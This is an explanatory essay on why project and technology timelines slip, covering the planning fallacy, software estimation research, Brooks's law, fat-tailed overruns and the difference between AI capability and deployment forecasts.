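# Why technology timelines slip: optimistic estimates, slow deployment and what they mean for AI forecasts

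## What counts as a slipped timeline

A technology timeline is an estimate of when a machine, program or method will work, or of when people will be using it. These estimates are often too short, but "later than expected" can describe either a missed estimate or just a long gap between design and completion. A software team that plans a project for six months and takes a year has missed its estimate by half a year. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician, designed a mechanical calculator called Difference Engine No. 2 between 1847 and 1849. The Science Museum in London first completed one, still without its printer, in June 1991, according to the Science Museum Group's *Babbage's Difference Engine No 2, 2002*. That wait of some 140 years may not count as a missed estimate, since Babbage never tried to build the machine, according to the Computer History Museum's *A Brief History*.

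To explain the software team's extra six months, we need to look at how the team made its estimate, while explaining the 140 years requires knowing who would have paid for the machine, who could have built it and who wanted what it produced. We would learn little about either case by treating both as "delay" and averaging them.

### From invention to diffusion

Economists commonly divide the life of a technology into stages, a scheme that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter in the first half of the twentieth century. In *Defining innovation*, Stoneman (2022) describes people generating new ideas and turning them into products and processes, which then spread across their potential users. In this scheme, an invention is the first design or demonstration that shows a thing can be done. Innovation is the work of turning it into a product or service that people can use, and diffusion is the spread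 of that product among its potential users.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same scheme to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a new method, such as the large language model, an invention, and they call the applications that firms build on it innovation. They distinguish adoption, which is one person's or one firm's decision to use a technology, from diffusion, the social process through which adoption rises. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country or industry.

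Different people tend to make the forecasts at each stage. Inventors and researchers forecast inventions, either unprompted or in surveys. They know the technical obstacle better than anyone else, but they tend to leave out what an invention still needs after the demonstration to be useful, such as parts, trained staff, infrastructure and rules that permit it. Economists call these complements. A researcher may give an honest date for a working prototype, and a newspaper may then print it as the product's arrival date.

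Engineers, managers and company founders forecast innovation, usually for projects they are about to run and often while seeking funding. Their plans include parts and staff, but are more likely to omit the record of similar projects and the faults that appear only when a design moves from the laboratory to commercial use, where unforeseen bugs are normal.

Forecasts of diffusion come mostly from economists, market analysts, governments and companies selling the technology. These forecasts usually leave out the work that users must do. A company can release software to everyone in a day, but, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people then need time to change their habits and workflows and to learn what the product gets wrong. Some technologies also require firms to reorganise or legislators to change the law, and a count of customers does not measure how far those changes have gone.

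The stages are a simplification. Products keep changing as they spread, partly because users discover their faults, so innovation and diffusion overlap and drive each other. The dates are also less certain than they look. Historians can defend several different years for the first radio or the first electronic computer, depending on which false starts they count, and the choice of year changes the length of any lag measured from it.

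### Measuring an overrun

For projects with an estimate, the standard measure is the schedule overrun, which expresses the error as a share of the estimate:

schedule overrun = (actual duration − estimated duration) ÷ estimated duration

The software team estimated six months and took twelve, so its overrun is (12 − 6) ÷ 6, or 100%. Had it finished in five months, the overrun would be about −17%. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019), a study of hydroelectric dams for a Canadian public inquiry, reports schedule overruns from −29% to +402%.

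The result depends heavily on which estimate goes into the formula. Flyvbjerg and Budzier start the clock at the decision to build and stop it when the project begins to earn revenue. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) likewise takes its baseline from the final investment decision. Project managers sometimes prefer a later baseline. The managers of the Great Belt and Øresund links, two large Scandinavian sea crossings, objected to published figures for their cost overruns, arguing that the comparison should start from a budget drawn up after politicians had approved design changes. In *Megaprojects and Risk*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues refused to use the later budget, mainly because the figures available at the decision to build are the ones that show whether the people deciding were well informed.

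The same dispute can arise when a team revises its estimate partway through a project. Suppose the software team sees trouble in its fourth month and issues a new plan for ten months in total. If the project takes twelve months, it overruns the new plan by 20% and the original six-month plan by 100%. Both figures are correct, but only the 100% helps someone judge how far to trust a new six-month estimate.

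The measure cannot be applied to two kinds of project. An abandoned project has no actual duration, so statistics on completed projects omit the worst outcome. A project without an estimate has nothing to divide the actual duration by. Nobody made an estimate for Difference Engine No. 2, so it has a waiting time but no overrun.

### The inside view and the outside view

A forecaster can estimate how long a project will take by listing its steps, judging how long each will take and adding up the times, which is called the inside view. The outside view is an estimate based on how long similar projects took, and those past projects are called the reference class. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) drew this distinction in *Intuitive Prediction*, calling the two approaches "internal" and "external". They used it to explain the planning fallacy, their term for people's tendency to underestimate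 how long their own task will take even when they know that similar tasks ran late.

Daniel Kahneman's favourite example came from his own work, and he published it with Dan Lovallo in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* in 1993. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year's work, according to the passage reproduced in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, he asked everyone to write down how many more months the team needed to produce a complete draft for the education ministry. The answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same point. The expert replied that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or needed more than ten. He thought this team was, if anything, slightly below average. The team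 carried on and finished about eight years later. Taking that as 96 months, the team overran the longest estimate by 220% and the shortest by more than 430%.

The expert had written down an estimate along with everyone else, so he made two incompatible forecasts of the same project within minutes, and he had known the information behind the better one all along. The story is weak evidence because it is a single case, chosen and told by the theory's own author, and its reference class came from one man's memory. It does show how the two methods can produce different forecasts without anyone learning a new fact. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, adds that schools rarely used the finished curriculum. Even an accurate forecast of the completion date would not have predicted how widely the curriculum would be used.

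Forecasters rarely take the outside view in practice. Flyvbjerg reports that he and his colleagues had reviewed several hundred cost and demand forecasts for transport projects, and none used a reference class. Part of the difficulty is choosing the class. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher predicting the sales of a new book. All hardcover novels would provide plenty of data, but the books differ too much. Books by the same author are much more like the new one, but there may be only a few of them, and the new one could easily sell outside their range. Books on the same topic might be the best compromise, but there is no rule for making the choice.

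Choosing a reference class is harder for new technology, because a product with no precedent has no obvious class. Kahneman and Tversky suggest a partial solution. The development costs of a new aircraft and a new drug are hard to compare in dollars, but the percentages by which such projects exceed their budgets are easier to compare, because they depend on how realistically people plan, which varies less between fields. The same reasoning favours expressing delays as percentages, but this works only where somebody made a plan. Kahneman and Tversky thought forecasters had little or no relevant record to consult when predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia.

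### Hofstadter's law

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote, "It always takes longer than you expect, even when you take into account Hofstadter's ..." He had in mind a computer chess champion, whose predicted arrival kept moving further into the future. It was already folk wisdom that things take longer than expected, but Hofstadter added that a planner who knows about delay and allows for it will still be late.

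Research supports the joke. Two years earlier, Kahneman and Tversky had observed that planners who add a slippage factor rarely add enough, because they anchor on the original estimate. If the software team remembers its past troubles and pads its estimate from six months to eight, but the work takes twelve, the padding cuts the overrun from 100% to 50%. That helps, but the project is still four months late.

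Taken literally, though, the law can never yield a date. If the team expects eight months, the law implies more than eight. If the team then raises its estimate to ten, the law implies more than ten, and so on for any figure. The law is also not always true, since roughly one in five of the dams that Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied finished on time or early.

A correction taken from data does not need to be repeated in this way. Suppose comparable projects overran their first estimates by a median of 50%. A team that first estimated six months would correct this to nine and stop, because the 50% already measures the gap between first estimates and outcomes. Adding another 50% to the nine months would count the same delay twice. The method depends on planners continuing to estimate as they did before. If they learn that someone will add 50% to whatever they submit, they may submit different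 numbers.

### Capability forecasts and deployment forecasts

A capability forecast is a prediction of when an AI system will be able to do something. A deployment forecast is a prediction of when people will use AI for something at a given scale, or when that use will have a given effect, such as on employment. Some forecasters distinguish the two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 report on a survey of AI researchers, asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and instructed respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". A respondent could, without contradiction, give an early date and expect most employers to take decades longer to adopt them.

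Many public predictions mix capability forecasts with deployment forecasts. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The quoted words are a capability forecast. His advice about training also depends on a deployment forecast, that hospitals would soon use the technology and need fewer doctors. Narayanan notes, in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that radiology is projected to grow for decades, apparently not because anyone has identified a capability at which radiologists outperform AI. Hinton was therefore either badly wrong or only somewhat early, depending on which forecast one judges.

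Precise wording does not remove the problem, because the easiest questions to settle tend to concern narrow skills. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters can be right about such a question without knowing when firms will reorganise their work. Deployment forecasts are also vague, because the timing varies by sector. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while many other sectors face substantial obstacles.

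The two kinds of forecast also call for different reference classes. One can check a capability forecast against the record of earlier predictions about what machines would be able to do, and a deployment forecast against how long earlier technologies took to spread once they worked. The time a capability takes to spread may also depend on how long it took to develop. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the speed of diffusion as a separate question. Some of the people it covers expect sufficiently capable systems to solve their own deployment problems, and others expect regulation, liability and organisational change to slow deployment however capable the systems are.

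Using the same correction for capability and deployment forecasts can make them worse. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a system will be able to do a certain job in four years and that most employers will use it two years later, six years from now. Instead, the capability arrives in three years and widespread use takes another six, for a total of nine. Widespread use took 50% longer than forecast, while the capability arrived 25% early. If the forecaster corrects only for the delay and stretches the next four-year capability forecast to six years, the change is in the wrong direction. Correcting only for the early arrival would cut the next six-year deployment forecast to four and a half years, half the time widespread use took before.

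## Why people underestimate how long their own projects will take

If a software team planned for six months and took twelve, those two figures alone don't explain the delay. The team may have misjudged the work. It may have thought twelve months more likely but said six to win approval. Or it may have given a reasonable estimate that a client picked because it was the shortest one offered. To tell these causes apart, researchers have run experiments and compared settings in which only some of them can operate.

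### The planning fallacy

In a 1977 report, published as a paper in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky blamed the planning fallacy on the inside view, forecasting from the details of the job at hand. A builder who goes through a job step by step leaves late deliveries, strikes and unusual weather out of the schedule because each is unlikely, but any one of them is enough to delay the building. People have a poor intuitive grasp of how quickly these small risks add up. With ten independent risks, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

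Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking sometimes causes the same error, but they doubted that it was the whole explanation, because people often underestimate even when they face a penalty for doing so. They had few measurements to support this beyond a study of engineers who misjudged how long power-station repairs would take. Some fifteen years later, in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) still found little research on the subject, and they ran five studies with university students. In the first four, students predicted when they would finish a task, and the researchers then found out when they did.

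| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Academic work planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School project, with students thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| One-hour computer tutorial, no special instructions | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |

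The thesis writers took 64% longer on average than they had predicted, and that figure excludes four of the 37 students, who had still not finished two semesters later. The researchers also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date. The predictions still helped distinguish longer theses from shorter ones, since students who named later dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77).

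The students seem to have believed their predictions, rather than making them to impress the researchers or express a hope. In their second study, Buehler and colleagues told some of the students that the purpose was to check how accurate their predictions were, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. The students also said they were 74% certain, on average, of finishing their academic work by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. Many of them had deadlines, and most met those. On average, they expected to finish a week before the deadline and actually finished two days before it.

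The third study looked for the inside view directly by having students say aloud whatever came to mind while they predicted when they would finish a project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work and how it would go, 3% were about what might get in the way, and 7% were about past experience, mostly projects that had gone well. When the researchers asked about an earlier project that had run late, students could usually recall one, but they gave reasons that were more temporary and more specific to that project than the reasons they gave for a friend's lateness. Someone who blames a past delay on a one-time event has no reason to expect the next project to run late.

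If people are optimistic because they neglect the past, reminding them of it should reduce the optimism. In the fourth study, one group of students recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished before predicting when they would complete a computer tutorial. This made almost no difference. A second group also worked out what date their usual habits implied and described how they might come to finish on that date. These students predicted an average of 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished by the date they predicted, compared with 29% of students without special instructions. However, their individual predictions were no more accurate, and the averages matched because overestimates offset underestimates. These students had also imagined the work going slowly, which might have produced the effect by itself. Predictions based only on their remembered habits would have been too pessimistic,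 since they said they usually finished about a day before a deadline and most finished this task well before that.

In the last study, three observers predicted how long each student who had received no special instructions for the tutorial would take to finish it. All three saw the student's deadline and own prediction. One also saw the student's plans, another saw the student's past record, and the third saw both. The students had predicted 5.5 days and taken 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. Almost half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with about 2% of the students. Yet observers who saw the plans but not the record predicted 8.0 days, so access to the record explains only a little of the difference. It seems to matter more that the observers were judging whether a plan was believable, while the students were making one. The observers were no more accurate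 than the students, because they overestimated the time instead of underestimating it.

These studies are good evidence that people underestimate how long their projects will take even when they have no contract to win or other reason to mislead anyone. However, the participants were undergraduates working alone on small tasks, so the findings may not apply as well to professionals, who have clients, colleagues and some practice at estimating.

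### What software estimates leave out

Much of the research on professionals comes from Magne Jørgensen of the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, his summary of the field on InfoQ, reports that software projects overrun their effort estimates by about 30% on average and that surveys since the 1980s show little improvement.

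People underestimate their projects partly because they forget some of the work. A developer who lists five tasks and correctly estimates each at 20 hours will promise 100 hours. If the job also needs 20 hours of installation and 10 hours of meetings, it will overrun by 30% even though every estimate on the list was right. Jørgensen reports that estimates improve when companies use checklists of easily forgotten activities and records of how much time earlier projects spent on unplanned work. A checklist will not help a developer who remembers every task but expects each to go smoothly.

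Clients also change what they want. When the finished program does more than the one the developers estimated, part of the overrun comes from the additions, and only comparing the two specifications would show how much. The developers are still partly responsible for the low estimate, because experienced developers know that clients change their minds and could allow for it.

Asking the people involved is not enough to settle how much each cause contributes. In *Understanding Reasons for Errors in Software Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Moløkken studied estimation errors within one company, using interviews, written reports on 68 completed projects and a statistical analysis of the same projects. The reasons they found depended on the respondent's role and on how they collected and analysed the data. A company that asks only its project managers why projects run late will therefore get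 a partial answer.

### Anchoring on the client's number

Estimates also shift towards any number the estimator has recently heard, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment, software professionals estimated how many work-hours a system would need. Some were first told what the customer considered a reasonable figure, but also that the customer knew very little about the matter and that they should ignore the figure. Those told 50 hours gave an average estimate of 99, those told 1,000 averaged 555, and those given no figure averaged 456. Most participants said the number had not affected them at all.

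Unlike the planning fallacy, anchoring can push an estimate either way, as the 1,000-hour figure did. It leads to consistent underestimates only because the numbers developers are given, such as budgets and hoped-for delivery dates, tend to be low. The wording of a question can also act as an anchor. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, found that software professionals gave much lower estimates when asked how much they could complete in a given number of hours than when asked how many hours the work would need. Erik Løhre, who ran anchoring trials with 381 professional developers, told Science Norway that a client who suggests a figure runs a greater risk of delay than one who only asks for an estimate.

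Laboratory results like these probably exaggerate the problem. Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies from various countries to estimate the same five projects, and misleading information had much smaller effects than in the laboratory. Aranda (2011) reviews the experiment in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*.

Some teams guard against anchoring with Planning Poker, in which developers choose their estimates separately and reveal them together, so that nobody is influenced by the first number spoken. In *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, a review of 65 articles, Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017) found that anchoring was the most studied bias. They point out that Planning Poker doesn't correct for optimism. If all the developers expect the work to go well, they will all give low estimates.

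### Listing the risks

In *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism of and Over-Confidence*, Jørgensen suspected that thinking about what could go wrong could make people more optimistic, even though it seems an obvious cure for optimism. He suspected this partly because of an earlier study in which students who listed twelve ways to fail an exam expected to do better than students who listed three. In four experiments, he randomly assigned professionals to do either a little or somewhat more work identifying risks before making a judgment.

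Ukrainian developers' median estimate for a small web system was 160 hours with the short exercise and 150 with the longer one. Vietnamese developers' median estimates for the same system were 120 and 80 hours, and Polish developers' median estimates for a different system were 316 and 200. Norwegian project managers estimated the chance that a conference would succeed. Those who had listed about three risks put it at 55%, and those who had listed about eight put it at 70%.

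The evidence is suggestive at best, because individual estimates varied so much that none of the three differences in hours was statistically significant. Jørgensen relies on all four experiments having found an effect in the same direction, which would happen by luck about one time in sixteen. He also suggests, plausibly, that people name the worst danger first and then struggle to add lesser ones. They may then make their estimate with a trivial risk in mind, or take the struggle as a sign that little can go wrong. The Polish developers did list their risks in roughly that order, and 15 of 25 rated their first risk as severe, compared with 3 of 23 for their last. Jørgensen still recommends identifying risks, but is concerned about people who make a quick estimate immediately afterwards.

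The estimates in the Polish experiment can be roughly checked against actual results, because four companies had already built essentially the same system. They had needed a median of about 700 hours, more than twice what either group of developers estimated. Changing requirements and the connection to the client's existing database were among the risks the developers most often ranked first. The database connection had been a major cause of overruns when the companies built the system, so many of the developers had identified the right problem but still allowed far too little time for it.

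### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need training, which takes time from those who know the work, and a larger team has more coordinating to do.

Coordination grows faster than the team. If each of n people may need to talk to each of the others, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. A team of five has 10 pairs and a team of ten has 45, so doubling the team more than quadruples the number of pairs who may need to talk.

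If a team of five has 720 hours of work left, and each person works 40 hours a week and spends one of them with each colleague, the team has 180 hours a week for the work. It will finish in four weeks. To finish sooner, the manager adds five people. Once trained, each of the ten spends nine hours a week on coordination and 31 on the work. That makes 310 hours a week, so doubling the staff raises output by only 72%.

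Training makes matters worse. Suppose it lasts three weeks, during which the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up 20 hours a week of an experienced colleague's time. The original five then have 11 productive hours a week each, so they complete 165 hours of work in those three weeks instead of 540. The full team needs another 1.8 weeks for the remaining 555 hours. The project finishes after 4.8 weeks, more than five days later than it would have without the extra staff.

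The outcome depends on how much work remains. With 2,160 hours left, the original team would need twelve weeks and the enlarged team about nine and a half. The formula also counts every possible pair of team members, and managers can reduce the number of pairs who must coordinate by dividing a project into parts that need little contact. But planners who treat people and months as interchangeable will underestimate large projects even if they judge every task correctly. Some evidence suggests that people allow for coordination, but not enough. In a study of teams building with Lego, members of two-person teams predicted 23 minutes of work in total, and members of four-person teams predicted 30. Both groups tended to underestimate the work, and the larger teams did so by more.

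### Deliberate low estimates

The causes so far can mislead honest people, but some people know that the work will take longer than they say. A contractor may give a low estimate to win a bid, and a public official may do so to get a project approved, expecting that nobody will cancel it once it is half built. Developers lower their estimates under pressure from their managers. Matsubara, who set out to help developers defend their estimates, describes them deliberately changing the figures for reasons unrelated to the work, and so committing to dates they cannot meet.

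Clients can encourage optimistic bids without meaning to. In *How to Get a Low Price on Your Next Software Development Project*, Jørgensen argues that clients bear much more of the blame for these bids than most people believe. Bidders forecast lower costs when a client mentions an unrealistically low price or suggests that attractive work may follow.

A deliberate underestimate is hard to distinguish from a sincere wish to please. It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), a site that reviews software research, describes a study of 374 developers in which those who put more emphasis on relationships and social context were more easily biased in their estimates. They may simply pay more attention to hints about what a client wants to hear. Even for small personal tasks, the evidence on whether people give optimistic estimates to look good is mixed. Buehler and colleagues found no sign that their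 students were doing so, but in another experiment the optimism disappeared when people made their predictions anonymously.

Flyvbjerg has argued that much of the underestimation in large public works must be deliberate. He reasons that honest mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates, and that forecasters would learn from them over the decades. Since the errors persist and are mostly underestimates, he concludes that somebody benefits from them. But most errors can be underestimates even when every forecaster is honest and unbiased.

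### Choosing the most optimistic bid

Suppose a job will take 1,000 hours whoever does it. Each bidder's estimate is equally likely to be 800, 1,000 or 1,200 hours, so the estimates are right on average. A client collects three independent bids and accepts the lowest.

The lowest bid is 800 unless all three bidders say something higher, which happens with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27. The client therefore accepts an 800-hour bid 19 times in 27. The lowest bid is 1,200 only when all three say 1,200, once in 27, and it is 1,000 the other 7 times. The average winning estimate is

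(19 × 800 + 7 × 1,000 + 1 × 1,200) ÷ 27 ≈ 867 hours.

The job still takes 1,000 hours, and the average overrun is about 17%. With six bidders, the average winning estimate falls to about 818 hours, so more competition makes the winning estimate less realistic. Economists call this the winner's curse. Anyone who studied only the completed contracts would see that the estimates were consistently too low and might suspect fraud or wishful thinking, although neither was a cause.

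The same thing can happen without a bidding round. If a manager has ten proposals and funds the three that look quickest, the time estimates in those three will tend to be too low. In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen argues that this effect can arise wherever people choose between alternatives based on cost or effort, and that researchers have neglected it.

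There is evidence that selection matters a good deal in software. In his InfoQ article, Jørgensen reports a tendency to underestimate when providers compete on price, but none when companies do the work for themselves, where estimates may even be too high. That difference is hard to explain if every developer suffers from a strong planning fallacy. But it may not be due to selection alone, because bidders who compete on price also hear clients' figures and have a reason to quote low deliberately. Selection also can't explain the late theses, since nobody chose the students for their predicted dates. Honest optimism is probably common, and competition for work probably adds to it.

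### Misjudging work already done

Most corrections for optimism assume that people know how long their past work took. The results of a trial of AI coding tools, described by the programmer Simon Willison, give reason to doubt this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one.

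Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster, which Dubach (2026) contrasts with the measured slowdown. By these figures, developers would forecast 76 minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, spend 119 minutes on it, and later believe they had spent about 80.

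The slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks the true gains are probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. Developers who ran several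 AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The direction of the effect has thus probably reversed since the first trial, but METR still treats developers' own reports of large gains as unreliable. Buehler and colleagues studied a different problem. Their students could remember finishing late but didn't use that memory when making new estimates, whereas METR's developers misjudged work they had just done. Some psychologists argue that people underestimate how long future tasks will take mainly because they remember past ones as shorter than they were. Where that is true, looking back at past tasks will not correct an estimate unless somebody recorded how long they took.

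### When the estimate is not a prediction

In laboratory studies of tasks that last only a few minutes, people often overestimate how long they will need. One explanation is that people are unsure how long things take and guess towards the middle of the range they know, which would make their estimates too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. If so, part of what looks like optimism about large projects is uncertainty. This does not explain all the evidence, since the students in the tutorial experiment had about an hour's work to do and still finished later than they predicted, mostly because of when they got round to it. Laboratory tasks that start immediately do not measure that kind of delay.

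An estimate may not be a prediction at all. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen surveyed 42 software companies and 423 developers and found that they meant many different things by "estimate", often without saying which. The differences matter because projects have more room to run late than to finish early. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of taking six months, a 30% chance of taking eight, a 20% chance of taking ten and a 10% chance of taking fifteen. The most likely duration is six months, the average is 8.3, and a manager who wants to be 90% sure of finishing on time should allow ten. An engineer who estimates six months has correctly named the most likely duration, but there is still a 60% chance that the project will take longer.

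Managers may also use an estimate as a target, setting an early date to keep people working because they believe work expands to fill the time available (Parkinson's law). Jørgensen accepts that an estimate that is too high can reduce productivity, although one that is too low can lead to poor work that someone has to redo. In the tutorial experiment, the students who predicted later dates did not take significantly longer than the others, so their more realistic predictions don't seem to have slowed them much. Those students were predicting for a researcher, though, and nobody was managing them. The date in a commercial project's plan may have been a target from the start, and if so, a late finish is weak evidence about what the engineers believed.

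## How late projects run, and why the worst run very late

Most project records include an estimate and a finishing date, which are enough to measure how late projects run, but nothing about what the engineers believed. In some of the largest collections, the typical project finished close to its estimate, but a few took many times longer than estimated and raised the average overrun.

### The disputed Standish figures

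The best-known figures on late software come from *Chaos* (1995), a survey of 365 IT executives by the Standish Group, a research firm. It covered 8,380 applications. Only 16% of projects succeeded, which Standish defined as finishing on time, on budget and with every feature originally specified. The average overrun was 189% for cost and 222% for time. Standish's *Extreme Chaos* (2001) put the time overrun lower, at 63%, and its *CHAOS Summary 2009* gave 72% for 2006 and 79% for 2008.

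If these figures were right, the software industry would have cut its delays by more than two thirds in about six years. Other surveys show little improvement since the 1980s, so it is more likely that Standish's sample changed. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006), in *How large are software cost overruns*, found the 189% far higher than the figures in similar surveys and suspected that Standish had sampled too many failures. Standish also described the number inconsistently, sometimes as the overrun and sometimes as the total cost relative to the estimate, which would make the overrun only 89%. By one of its descriptions, the average covers only troubled and cancelled projects.

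*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) criticises Standish's definition of a successful project. The definition penalises only overruns, so a company can score almost perfectly by doubling all its estimates, while one whose estimates are too high as often as too low will have about half its projects rated as failures. Averaging the two companies' results would reveal little about either. The paper applies Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and concludes that the results did not reflect how the projects went.

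### Software and IT projects

Company records are a better source than executives' recollections. *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) analysed 106 projects at Landmark Graphics, a Houston software company. On average, the projects took twice as long as estimated, and the worst overran by almost 700%. The ratio of actual to estimated time followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio followed a bell curve. If such a distribution is centred on the estimate, a project is as likely to take at least twice the estimated time as to take half of it or less.

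Little found that the range of uncertainty in Landmark's estimates stayed nearly the same throughout a project, although managers often assume that it narrows over time, in a "cone of uncertainty". *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021), a blog post on the Landmark data, points out that some of the apparent improvement elsewhere may be arithmetic, because a sensible estimate of the total can't be shorter than the time already spent. Six months into a project that will take twelve, the lowest possible estimate is six months, too low by a factor of two. After nine months, it is too low by a factor of only 1.33. Estimates of the total therefore get closer to the truth even if the manager has learned nothing.

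Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected a much larger sample of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half from companies and half from US government agencies. Among the 4,677 projects with both an estimated and an actual cost, the median project cost about as much as budgeted, but the mean ratio of actual to budgeted cost was 1.8. The highest ratio came from a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, which alone added 0.06 to the mean.

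These costs have a fat tail, meaning extreme outcomes are far more common than under a bell curve. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fits the tail well. Under a power law, the share of projects whose ratio of actual to estimated cost exceeds x is proportional to 1/xᵃ, so a smaller a means a fatter tail. (The paper reports a + 1, the exponent of the probability density.) For projects that cost more than twice their budget, a was about 1.3, so the number of projects above a given ratio falls by a factor of about 2.5 each time that ratio doubles.

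The researchers had schedule data for only 962 projects. In that data, the power law began at 8% over the estimate and had an exponent of about 2.3, so each doubling of the ratio of actual to estimated time cuts the number of projects that reach it by a factor of about five. By these figures, extreme delays are rarer than extreme cost overruns but still much more common than under a bell curve. They are also easy to miss in a small sample, because with this exponent the worst ratio among 100 projects tends to be about 2.7 times the worst among ten.

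Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that IT projects have no average cost overrun, which seems too strong because their best fit for the whole tail has a finite average. They base the claim on part of the tail, where their estimates of the exponent a fall below 1. A power law has an infinite average when a is 1 or less.

Actual overruns could be worse than their data suggest. Only 29 of the 367 companies they approached agreed to take part, and companies that keep good records may also run projects better. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects, which can be among the worst. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) describes a programme launched in 2002 to computerise the health service in England. Its budget had grown from £2.3 billion to £12.4 billion by 2011, when the British government decided to dismantle the programme.

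### One-off and repeatable projects

Ansar and Flyvbjerg asked whether organisations do better when they build the same thing repeatedly. They compared NASA, which they say designs most of its missions as one-offs, with SpaceX, which flies the same rockets many times and upgrades them in stages. They timed projects from the decision to invest (for SpaceX, the signing of the contract) to the first successful launch.

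| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with schedule overrun data | 122 | 15 |
| Missions that ran late | 9 in 10 | All |
| Mean schedule overrun | 57.2% | 39.8% |
| Median schedule overrun | 34.8% | 28.8% |
| Average actual duration | 82.3 months | 49.2 months |

SpaceX was much faster than NASA, but Ansar and Flyvbjerg found no significant difference between their schedule overruns (p = 0.48). SpaceX promised about three years and took about four, while NASA promised a little over four and took nearly seven. Repetition seems to have shortened SpaceX's work, but its promises were shorter too, so it was still late. The researchers attribute this mainly to strategy, since SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, sets early dates to motivate staff and attract customers.

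With only 15 SpaceX missions, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The speed comparison is also not entirely fair, because planners usually know more when they sign a contract than when they first decide to invest, and some of NASA's missions may have been harder. SpaceX looks even better on cost, with an average overrun of 1.1% against NASA's 90%, but its figure compares only what customers agreed to pay with what they finally paid. Under a fixed-price contract, SpaceX can overspend its own budget without the customer paying more.

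Repetition also makes delays less harmful, which overrun percentages don't capture. A dam that is 90% complete holds back no water, so a delay postpones all of its benefits. SpaceX, by contrast, was already flying its Falcon 9 rocket while it developed the upgraded versions introduced in 2013, 2015 and 2018. A late upgrade would have postponed an improvement, but customers could still have launched satellites on the existing version.

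### Why fair estimates add up to a late plan

NASA's mean overrun was well above the median, as would happen if a few missions ran very late. In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, the software engineer Erik Bernhardsson suggests that this gap explains much of the trouble with planning. Developers may be good at estimating the median time for a task, which they have an even chance of beating, but bad at estimating the mean. The mean is higher because tasks have more room to run late than to finish early. If a one-week task is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks, the median is one week and the mean is about 1.17 weeks.

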